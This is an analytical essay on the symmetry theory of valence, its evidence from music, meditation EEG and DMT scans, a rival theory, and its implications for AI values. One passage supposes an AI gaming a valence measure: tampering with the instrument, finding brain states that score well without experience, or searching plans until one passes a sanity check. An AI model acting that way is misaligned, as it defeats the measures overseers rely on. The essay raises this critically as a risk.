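Most people in Western studies find dissonant chords unpleasant, but researchers disagree about why. *On the Relevance of Natural Stimuli for the Study of Brainstem Correlates* describes two old explanations. Hermann von Helmholtz attributed the unpleasantness to beating. Carl Stumpf thought consonant chords please us because their tones fuse, as if they were multiples of one fundamental frequency. The signature relies on Helmholtz's explanation, while the way the theory describes harmony seems closer to Stumpf's.

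Cross-cultural results conflict on whether people everywhere prefer consonance. *Dissonance encoding in human inferior colliculus covaries with individual differences* states that people prefer it even if they have never heard Western music with several parts, and links differences in how much people dislike dissonance to an early stage of the brain's processing of sound. But in a study published in 2016, Josh McDermott and colleagues played chords to the Tsimane', a people of the Bolivian Amazon with little exposure to Western music, who rated consonant and dissonant chords as equally pleasant. They could hear the difference, and they disliked rough, beating sounds as Americans do. Johnson cites a study of infants aged two and four months that found consonance to be a main factor in which sounds they liked, but he also notes that most animals don't seem to enjoy human music.

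None of this can refute the theory, which, as Johnson told Perry, is about consonance inside the head. A Tsimane' listener's brain might respond to both chords with equal harmony. For the same reason, Americans' enjoyment of major chords is weak support for the theory.

Gómez Emilsson is most impressed by a 2019 study of jhāna meditation by Paul Dennison, who used EEG to record the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. In Gómez Emilsson's account for the Qualia Research Institute, some of the recordings resembled a seizure but had clean rhythms at 5.6 and 11.23 hertz, almost exactly an octave apart. He called this "stunning" and said that most seizures lack such harmonics.

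The octave in the jhāna recordings could come from one regular rhythm with a slightly jagged shape, rather than from two rhythms in harmony, because any repeating wave that isn't a perfect sine curve contains components at two, three or more times its basic frequency. The spiky, three-per-second waves of absence epilepsy contain harmonics for the same reason, and people having those seizures usually lose awareness instead of feeling bliss. The jhāna recordings do show that an extremely pleasant state can be very regular. To connect pleasure with harmony, someone would have to show that the rhythm becomes more harmonious as the meditator feels better.

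The 2025 study by Vohryzek and colleagues used connectome harmonics themselves. The researchers gave volunteers DMT, a short-acting psychedelic, and on another occasion a placebo, during 28-minute scans. They analysed 17 of the 25 people they recruited, because the others dropped out or moved too much. DMT weakened the low harmonics, strengthened the high ones and made the mixture more varied. In a separate session, the volunteers rated the intensity of the experience every minute. Among the 14 people with good enough data, the variety of the mixture tended to rise and fall with these ratings, although the correlation was significant for only half of them individually.

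This is good evidence that connectome harmonics have something to do with experience. So is *Distributed harmonic patterns of structure-function dependence orchestrate human consciousness* (Luppi, Vohryzek and colleagues, 2023), which found stable results in 18 people scanned twice, two to four weeks apart. But the DMT study didn't compare harmonics with pleasantness, which is different from intensity, since terror can be as intense as bliss. Nor did it calculate the dissonance of pairs. The DMT study also counts against Gómez Emilsson's expectation that psychedelics give all the harmonics more energy, because the low ones lost some.

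### The experiment a neuroscientist asked for

In 2021 Johnson posted an introduction to the theory on an online forum, writing that suffering and dissonance in the brain always occur together. A neuroscientist replied that she knew of no evidence for this and proposed a simple test: scan people while they do things that make them suffer or feel peaceful, and see whether the signature changes. She couldn't understand how anyone could be so confident before running it. She also asked why synchrony between brain areas with different functions should feel good, since a lack of synchrony seems to help the brain keep similar memories separate.

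Johnson answered that his group had little money and that brain imaging is messy. When she asked why he didn't use EEG, which is much cheaper, he said that it can't locate the sources of activity precisely enough. This objection has some merit, but in the same discussion Gómez Emilsson offered the jhāna EEG recordings as support for the theory, so unfavorable EEG results should count against it.

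Johnson said the group was analysing scans of people on MDMA and of people in jhāna. He said the first results looked "fairly promising" and that he hoped to have a paper under review within six months. Gómez Emilsson expected to publish EEG results from other blissful meditative states in 2022. Five years later, no one appears to have published a direct test of the signature against people's ratings of pleasantness.

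A negative result might not have settled much. Gómez Emilsson said in his 2020 overview that finding consonant harmonics in very positive states would validate the theory, but that failing to find them wouldn't invalidate it, because symmetry could show up in other ways. But if he would expect to keep the theory whatever the scans showed, a positive result shouldn't persuade anyone else very much.

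Johnson had suggested a more direct experiment in 2016. Researchers would use magnetic pulses to stimulate the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, with rhythms at 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8 hertz and so on, then repeat this with the rhythms slightly out of tune, at 1.01, 2.01, 3.98 and so on. He predicted that the first pattern would feel much better. This is a better test than music because the two patterns are so similar that evolution or learned associations could hardly explain a large difference. The experiment would be hard to do, because ordinary magnetic stimulation doesn't reach that deep and some of the mistuned rhythms drift apart slowly. For example, those at 2.01 and 3.98 hertz would take about 12 seconds to fall fully out of step. Johnson's easier version would send electrical pulses to the vagus nerve through the ear, in or out of time with music.

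### Rocks, stars and the meaning of symmetry

Jessica Taylor, who reviewed *Principia Qualia*, thought Johnson was testing too early. She objected that he treated symmetry in the physical system as a sign of symmetry in the experience, skipping the chemistry, neurons and psychology that lie between physics and feeling. By that reasoning, a uniform rock would count as happy. Johnson replied that symmetry often appears at several scales at once, so it might connect physics to feeling. That is a reason to hope that the levels match, but they presumably don't in the case of the rock.

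Johnson could give a better answer, which is that the theory concerns the object that describes an experience, so if a rock has no experience, it has no valence either. *Principia Qualia* notes that if you make a system as symmetrical as possible, its consciousness drops rapidly by integrated information theory's measure. But this answer requires a way of telling which things are conscious, and Johnson doesn't have one.

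He also told Perry that human pleasure and pain might be a "rounding error" beside what is going on in stars, black holes and "quantum fuzz". He found it suspicious that the Big Bang began in a very symmetrical state, and for that reason guessed that the universe is closer to heaven than to hell. Someone who thinks the early universe may have been blissful because it was symmetrical can't reject Taylor's happy rock simply for being absurd. He needs a theory to determine which of the two is conscious, and without one he has almost no support for his guess about heaven.

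It isn't clear what "symmetry" means, even for a human brain. A commenter on the forum pointed out that Johnson had mentioned several measures, including the number of changes that leave an object the same and how far one can compress its description. These measures can conflict with each other and with how an experience feels. When a stubbed toe drives out every other thought, the experience seems to contain very little information, so it should be easy to compress, but it feels awful. Gómez Emilsson answers that the worst experiences are *nearly* symmetrical, like a crystal lattice with a break in it. If so, more symmetry doesn't always mean more pleasure, and the theory needs a measure that distinguishes near symmetry from perfect symmetry.

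The choice of object matters as much as the choice of measure. If you draw an ellipse on a graph and stretch one axis, you can get a circle, which has far more symmetry, though the graph contains the same information. The Qualia Research Institute says the theory would be ill-defined if the choice were arbitrary, and suggests preferring the object that needs the least transformation from the physical description. Johnson told the commenter that the right measure should become obvious once a full theory of consciousness exists, and conceded that his was a "dependent formalism". That description is fair, but it means no one can currently calculate the symmetry of any experience.

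### Valence as movement away from death

Balduzzi (2026) proposes another candidate for a mathematical theory of valence in *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale*. In this theory, feeling good is registering, through the body's own signals, that you are moving away from death, and feeling bad is registering that you are moving towards it.

The theory measures a system's responsiveness by the overall size of its Jacobian, a table showing how much each action would change if the system's internal settings changed a little. At death nothing responds, so the size is zero. Valence is the rate at which the logarithm of this size changes, counting only changes that come through internal signals such as pain, hunger and expectations. Because of the logarithm, the same meal matters more to a starving animal than to a well-fed one. In a simulated body, Balduzzi cut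 off the food supply and blocked the hunger signal. The energy reserve ran down as before, but valence stayed at zero. The theory explains in the same way why a stroke can destroy brain tissue painlessly.

Balduzzi's theory gives no valence to rocks, stars, the Big Bang or language models, because they do nothing to keep themselves going. The symmetry theory would allow all of these to have valence if they were conscious. Balduzzi also lists findings that would refute his own theory, including injuries that hurt without any internal signal of the damage, and pain that persists while the signals stay constant. His simulations only show that the definitions produce the expected patterns, so this theory too needs tests on people.

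Steady bliss may be the hardest case for Balduzzi's theory. It defines valence as a rate of change, so a body that is holding steady should feel roughly nothing, and a long-lasting feeling requires something to keep changing. But a meditator who sits still in jhāna for an hour doesn't seem to be getting further and further from death. Johnson's theory explains lasting bliss easily, since a pattern can stay symmetrical for as long as it lasts. A hungry person's first mouthful of bread is harder for Johnson, who has to explain why it makes the brain more symmetrical than the tenth does.

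## What a theory of valence would change about the values given to AI

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Johnson explained where in AI safety he thought it would help to be able to calculate exactly how good or bad any experience feels. He divides the field into three problems. The technical problem is how to build an AI that can improve itself and still stay predictable and safe. The political problem is how to get people to use a good technical solution, which they may fail to do under bad institutions. The philosophical problem is what people are trying to do with AI in the first place, and this is the one his institute worked on.

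Discussions of the philosophical problem often start from the complexity of value thesis, which Johnson credits to Yudkowsky. It holds that human values have many independent parts, and that a future missing one of them could lose most of its worth. Johnson pictured a space with perhaps a thousand dimensions, in which the futures people would call good fill a region hardly bigger than a point. A future that kept everything else people value but lacked freedom would fall outside that region. He thinks this explains much of the worry about AI, because a powerful system would have to keep the world inside the region while changing almost everything else.

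Johnson offered a "unity of value thesis" as an alternative. Eating ice cream, living in a just society and talking with someone you love may all be valuable for the same reason, which is that they feel good. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Only experiences are valuable in themselves.
2. What makes an experience valuable is its valence.
3. Valence has a simple structure that people can discover.
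4. So the right target for AI may be much simpler than the complexity of value thesis says.

He put all this tentatively, with a "maybe" or a "could be" at almost every step.

### Whether only experience has value

Johnson supported the first premise with an image from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom warned against building a "Disneyland with no children", a civilisation full of technological marvels with nobody to enjoy them. Johnson said most AI safety research tries to make sure there is a Disneyland, and few people are working to make sure there is anyone to enjoy it.

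Most people would agree that such a world is worthless. This suggests that nothing has value unless somebody is conscious, but that claim is too weak to establish the argument's conclusion, because a person can accept it and also value friendship or knowledge. A friendship between two people is worth more than the pleasant feelings they get out of it, even though a friendship between two unconscious machines might be worth nothing.

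The philosopher Robert Nozick argued against the stronger claim in 1974. He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked, such as writing a great novel, while you floated in a tank. If only experience mattered, you should plug in for life. Many people say they wouldn't, because they want to write the novel, not just feel as if they had.

One reply is that people dislike giving up the life they know. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by telling students to imagine they had always been in such a machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. Close to half chose to stay, so some of the force of Nozick's example comes from attachment to the familiar. But many of the others wanted to leave for a real life they knew nothing about, which is hard to explain if they cared only about how their lives felt.

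### The graduate and the opioid blocker

For the second premise, Gómez Emilsson imagined someone who believes she truly wants academic success. On graduation day, somebody gives her an opioid antagonist, a drug that blocks the brain's own opioids. He said the day would feel meaningless to her, which would reveal that she had wanted the "hedonic gloss", the pleasantness of the experience, all along.

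He cited no trial of this, and the prediction is probably too strong. People take naltrexone, an opioid blocker, for months to treat alcohol dependence, and most of them don't report that life has lost its meaning. Even if the day did feel flat, that would show only that her joy depends on opioids. To find out whether joy was what she wanted, you would have to make her choose between the degree and the joy. Many students would choose the degree, and not only for the salary.

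Gómez Emilsson also relied on a finding from neuroscience that liking, wanting and learning can occur separately. An addict may crave a drug that she no longer enjoys. He used this to argue against the idea that pleasure is just the signal that trains an animal to repeat what it did. If pleasure and training can each happen without the other, they aren't the same thing. This is a good argument, but it weakens his other claim that people are mostly "climbing the valence gradient", or moving towards whatever feels better. If people can want things without liking them, they may want some things for reasons other than how they feel.

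Perry raised Tomasik's view as an alternative. On this view, no state is good or bad in itself. A learning algorithm in the brain evaluates states and labels some of them "good", and being in pain is just what it is like to be an agent that has made such an evaluation. Gómez Emilsson answered that valence should then disappear when a person has stopped planning and pursuing goals, whereas meditators report that bliss can be strongest in those states. That counts against tying valence to planning, but the algorithm Tomasik has in mind could go on evaluating after the planning stops. To refute Tomasik's view, someone would have to show that the evaluating had stopped too.

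### One value or a common scale

Johnson's evidence for unity came from brain scans, which he said show that eating a chocolate bar activates the same brain regions as a transcendent religious experience. A study by Michael Ferguson and colleagues offers some support. They scanned 19 devout Mormons and found that the nucleus accumbens, which also responds to food and music, became active around the time the volunteers felt the Spirit most strongly.

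But we would expect to see the shared regions whether chocolate and worship had one value in common or the brain measured two different values on a common scale. People have to choose between things like a bar of chocolate and an evening at church, so the brain needs some way to compare them. Two goods can have the same price even if people want them for different reasons, and a common scale in the brain could work the same way. The scans are also coarse. Each region contains millions of neurons, and the two experiences may use different ones.

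The unity thesis has an attraction that doesn't depend on scans. Human preferences conflict, as when somebody wants both to smoke a cigarette and to give up smoking, and an AI that tried to satisfy all of them would get contradictory instructions. Johnson praised the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong for taking this inconsistency seriously, and argued for finding out what generates the preferences. If valence generates them, it could provide a way to settle the conflicts.

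Even then, an AI could use a theory of valence to measure how good each experience feels, but not to decide how to add experiences up. People who agree about how a headache feels can still disagree about whether mild pleasure for a million people can make up for an hour of agony for one, or whether it is better to have ten billion happy people or twenty billion slightly less happy ones. An AI with the power to shape the future would need answers to these questions.

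### From what is to what ought to be

Valence realism, as the guests define it, is only the claim that valence is a real property of experience. Johnson granted that it takes "another leap" to say that anyone ought to increase it. He thinks valence is very important ethically, but he wanted to describe it without favouring any ethical theory, hoping that a clear description would make the ethical questions easier.

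Perry asked why pain has a special moral status that experiencing red or blue lacks. Gómez Emilsson said he had "nothing terribly satisfying" to offer, but he cited Pearce's view that pleasure and pain are "self-intimating". On this view, someone in agony doesn't need an argument to know that the agony is bad, because its badness is part of how it feels. Gómez Emilsson predicted that any mind would conclude that valence was what mattered to it if it examined its experience in the right way.

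That may be right for a patient with a vague sense that something is wrong. But a mother grieving for her child might refuse the treatment because she thinks grief is the right response to what happened, and further examination of her harmonics seems unlikely to change her mind.

Pearce's idea also offers little help with a machine. If only those who feel pain can recognize that it is bad, an AI that feels nothing could know the whole theory of valence and be indifferent to it. The theory could help people decide what an AI should care about without first deriving "ought" from "is", but they would still have to make the AI care.

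### Hedonium and keeping options open

If valence is all that matters, then chocolate, justice and loved ones matter only as ways of producing it, and an AI might find a more efficient way. Perry asked whether everything would eventually become hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Johnson replied that he was "a fan of continuity" and disliked big unilateral moves. Gómez Emilsson wanted to keep options open, learn what is true about experience and choose afterwards, though he said this would take "a cosmic level of coordination".

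Both answers are reasons to hold off on hedonium while people are unsure, not reasons to reject it, and they weaken as the theory of valence improves. Near the end of the interview, Johnson said that the "grand goal" was to learn what makes a pattern good or bad and to "optimize our light cone", meaning every part of the universe that our actions could ever affect, for the good ones. Unless the good patterns turn out to be very varied, this goal sounds a lot like hedonium.

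The philosopher Will MacAskill told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that people shouldn't aim for one specific utopia, because they don't know enough about the best future and locking in today's best guesses could make mistakes permanent before anyone notices them. That is a reason for caution about a theory of valence too, however confident its supporters are. But an AI that leaves people free to change their minds has a more complicated aim than maximising valence, so it loses some of the simplicity Johnson hoped for.

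Taylor thought the measures of valence in *Principia Qualia* would plainly be bad to optimise. She values interestingness, which is closer to complexity than to symmetry. Johnson had drawn on a theory that brains try to minimise surprise, and she raised the well-known objection that the least surprising life is one spent in a dark room. A commenter on her review added that novelty, diversity and curiosity also make experience good, so one scale may not be enough.

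Johnson partly answers this in his book, where he describes boredom as a mechanism that stops the brain from getting stuck in pure order. That would explain why people tire of perfect symmetry. But if boredom only limits pleasure, an AI maximising pleasure would have reason to remove it. The result could be one perfect moment repeated forever, which is the kind of future the complexity of value thesis is meant to help avoid. Worse, if consciousness fades as symmetry nears its maximum, as Johnson also suggests, an AI that maximised symmetry might fill the universe with matter that felt nothing.

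### Why a simple target can still be hard to hit

Choosing a simple aim doesn't solve the technical problem of giving it to an AI. Chemists can define a diamond exactly, but nobody knows how to train an AI to reliably care about making diamonds rather than something that merely accompanied diamonds in its training. The same would be true of valence. Johnson (2015), in *How understanding valence could help make future AIs safer*, hoped that an exact definition of happiness would simplify both choosing what to maximise and loading it into an AI. It might well help with the choice, but it is less clear how it would help with the loading.

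An AI would also have to work from a measurement, and it could exploit any flaw in that measurement. It could tamper with the instrument, or find brain states that score well but involve no experience. Absence epilepsy is a worrying example, because a meter that measured harmony might rate its regular, harmonic waves highly while the patient was barely aware of anything. People could correct such a mistake in a clinic, but perhaps not after a powerful AI had spread it everywhere.

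The 2015 essay makes a more modest and more defensible proposal. Before an AI carried out a plan, people could ask it how the plan would affect the pattern that corresponds to happiness, and a large drop would be a warning. This "sanity check" assumes only that happiness matters somewhat, so Nozick could accept it. It would catch a plan that led to a Disneyland with no children, but not one that led to hedonium. If an AI searched through millions of plans for one that passed, the check would become another measure it could exploit.

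### Painless computing and irreversible uploading

Several of Johnson's other ideas don't depend on valence being the only thing of value. One concerns "mind crime", Bostrom's term for harm done to conscious beings inside a computer. For instance, an AI might simulate people to learn what they want, in enough detail that the simulated people suffered. Compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, already make programs run faster. Johnson imagined one that would also make the computation less painful. Given his physicalism, it would have to take the hardware into account, since the same program might cause pain on one chip and not on another.

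Whole brain emulation, or uploading, worried him for a similar reason. This is the proposal to scan a brain and run a copy on a computer. If consciousness depended on the hardware and the copies felt nothing, a society that had mostly uploaded itself might find it hard to go back, because the copies would act like the originals, claim to be conscious and recommend uploading to others.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, with Block and Tononi, lent support to this worry in *Nature* in 2026, arguing that silicon-based AI is unlikely ever to be conscious, however intelligent it becomes. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, objects that their sharp distinction between intelligence and consciousness relies on defining intelligence very broadly, as the performance of any function. Anything a psychologist could measure in a machine then counts as intelligence and never as a sign of consciousness.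 If Fleming is right, their distinction is little help in judging whether an upload would be conscious. But uploading everyone at once would be reckless while that question remains unsettled.

### Nihilism, coordination and misuse

Johnson called nihilism "absolutely an existential threat", since people who feel that nothing matters may see no reason to avoid risks. He hoped that technology for improving valence could be an antidote. Gómez Emilsson added that the question of suicide would seem nonsensical to someone with "value on tap". Such technology could greatly help people with depression, but its effect on AI risk is doubtful. Ambition and competition probably lead people to build AI hastily more than despair does, and people in steady bliss might worry even less about the dangers.

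Johnson also thought that a clear science of consciousness could create new Schelling points, which are options that people settle on without negotiating, as two friends who get separated might both go to the station clock. Countries could then coordinate around a shared picture of a good future. But two governments could agree about what happiness is and still have conflicting aims, because each might put its own citizens' happiness first.

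The same knowledge could also do harm. Johnson warned in 2015 that irresponsible use of it could lead to mass emotional manipulation and totalitarianism, and in *Principia Qualia* he declined to work out a formula for suffering because he feared publishing it would be dangerous. Taylor similarly said that, in a conflict, anyone who writes down exactly what they value shows an enemy how to destroy it.

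### Three views of personal identity

If an AI is meant to increase good experiences, it may matter who has them. Gómez Emilsson described three views of what a person is, using terms from the philosopher Daniel Kolak. *Closed individualism* is the common-sense view that you begin at birth, end at death and are a different being from everyone else. *Empty individualism* says that you are only a single moment of experience. *Open individualism* says that there is one consciousness and that everybody is it. Gómez Emilsson thinks closed individualism has trouble with perfect copies and merged minds, which AI might make possible, and that the other two views don't.

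Open individualism would also change ethics. A pig on a factory farm would be you, so its suffering would be your concern. Accepting one person's pain for the sake of another's pleasure would be like going to the dentist to avoid toothache later. This would remove a standard objection to maximising total happiness, that it ignores the difference between persons. It would also make hedonium easier to accept, because nobody would lose anything when blissful matter replaced them. Perry came close to this view when he said that "bliss is bliss" and belongs to nobody. He compared people who seek immortality through AI to someone trying to bring Windows 7 into the world of Windows 10.

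The guests were more cautious because of a free-rider problem. In a society where everyone worked for the universal consciousness, one selfish closed individualist could take what the others gave and gain power. Johnson said open individualism leaves no way to stop this, since it doesn't allow people to punish cheats when doing so also harms themselves. That seems too strong, because an open individualist could punish a cheat for the good of the whole, just as a person might refuse a third drink for their own good. Empty individualism has a different problem, since a self that exists only for a moment has no obvious reason to save for a later self's retirement.

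Gómez Emilsson recommended open individualism with reservations. He wanted a version that could survive competition with selfish agents, and called this an open question. The question has practical importance for AI, because a system that cared about all experience equally would still have to deal with systems that cared only about spreading themselves.

### How the speakers' views moved

In a 2023 reply to Taylor, Johnson wrote that he had stepped back from hedonic utilitarianism as a practical ethics. His argument seems to lead to this view, which holds that people should maximise pleasure and minimise pain. He now considered himself "a solid believer in virtue ethics", which concentrates on good character, and said that his aim in this research was knowledge. He also denied that *Principia Qualia* had called for filling the universe with pleasure. The change doesn't affect the symmetry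 theory, but it weakens the link to AI, since somebody who doesn't think that people should maximise valence has little reason to want a machine to do it.

Johnson's 2024 paper on AI consciousness is more about what machines might feel than what they should want. He argues that brains and computers differ greatly in the physical shape that matters for consciousness, and that the drive for efficient computing may protect against "s-risk", the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. Presumably he reasons that efficient systems tend to be symmetrical, and so would feel pleasure if they feel anything. But animal brains have evolved under pressure to save energy for hundreds of millions of years, and they still produce agony.

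Johnson still wants to be useful to AI safety. In an online comment, he wrote that alignment and consciousness research are different but "not orthogonal", and that he wanted to supply true ideas that language models would be bad at creating but good at using. He regretted storing important results in PDFs, because he had just learned that the main training collections didn't yet include PDFs. In *Symmetry, Beauty, and the Shape of Consciousness*, an interview about which intelligences should succeed humanity, Faggella presents Johnson as believing that human experience is a tiny part of the space of possible minds. If that is true, people know even less about what the best future would contain than MacAskill's warning suggests.

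Gómez Emilsson seems to have changed his views less. In late 2025 Adam Ford, who interviews scientists and philosophers about future technology, released a conversation with him on valence realism, consciousness and AI. Gómez Emilsson also appeared on Perry's later podcast, Mu, where they discussed basing ethics on open individualism and valence realism, as he had hoped to do in 2019. In *Andres Gomez Emilsson on Digital Sentience, the Binding Problem*, Perry also asked whether replacing humans with happy AIs would solve the alignment problem. On Gómez Emilsson's account of digital computers, AIs running on today's kind of hardware couldn't be happy, and a world that replaced people with them would be Bostrom's Disneyland without children, with nobody there to benefit.
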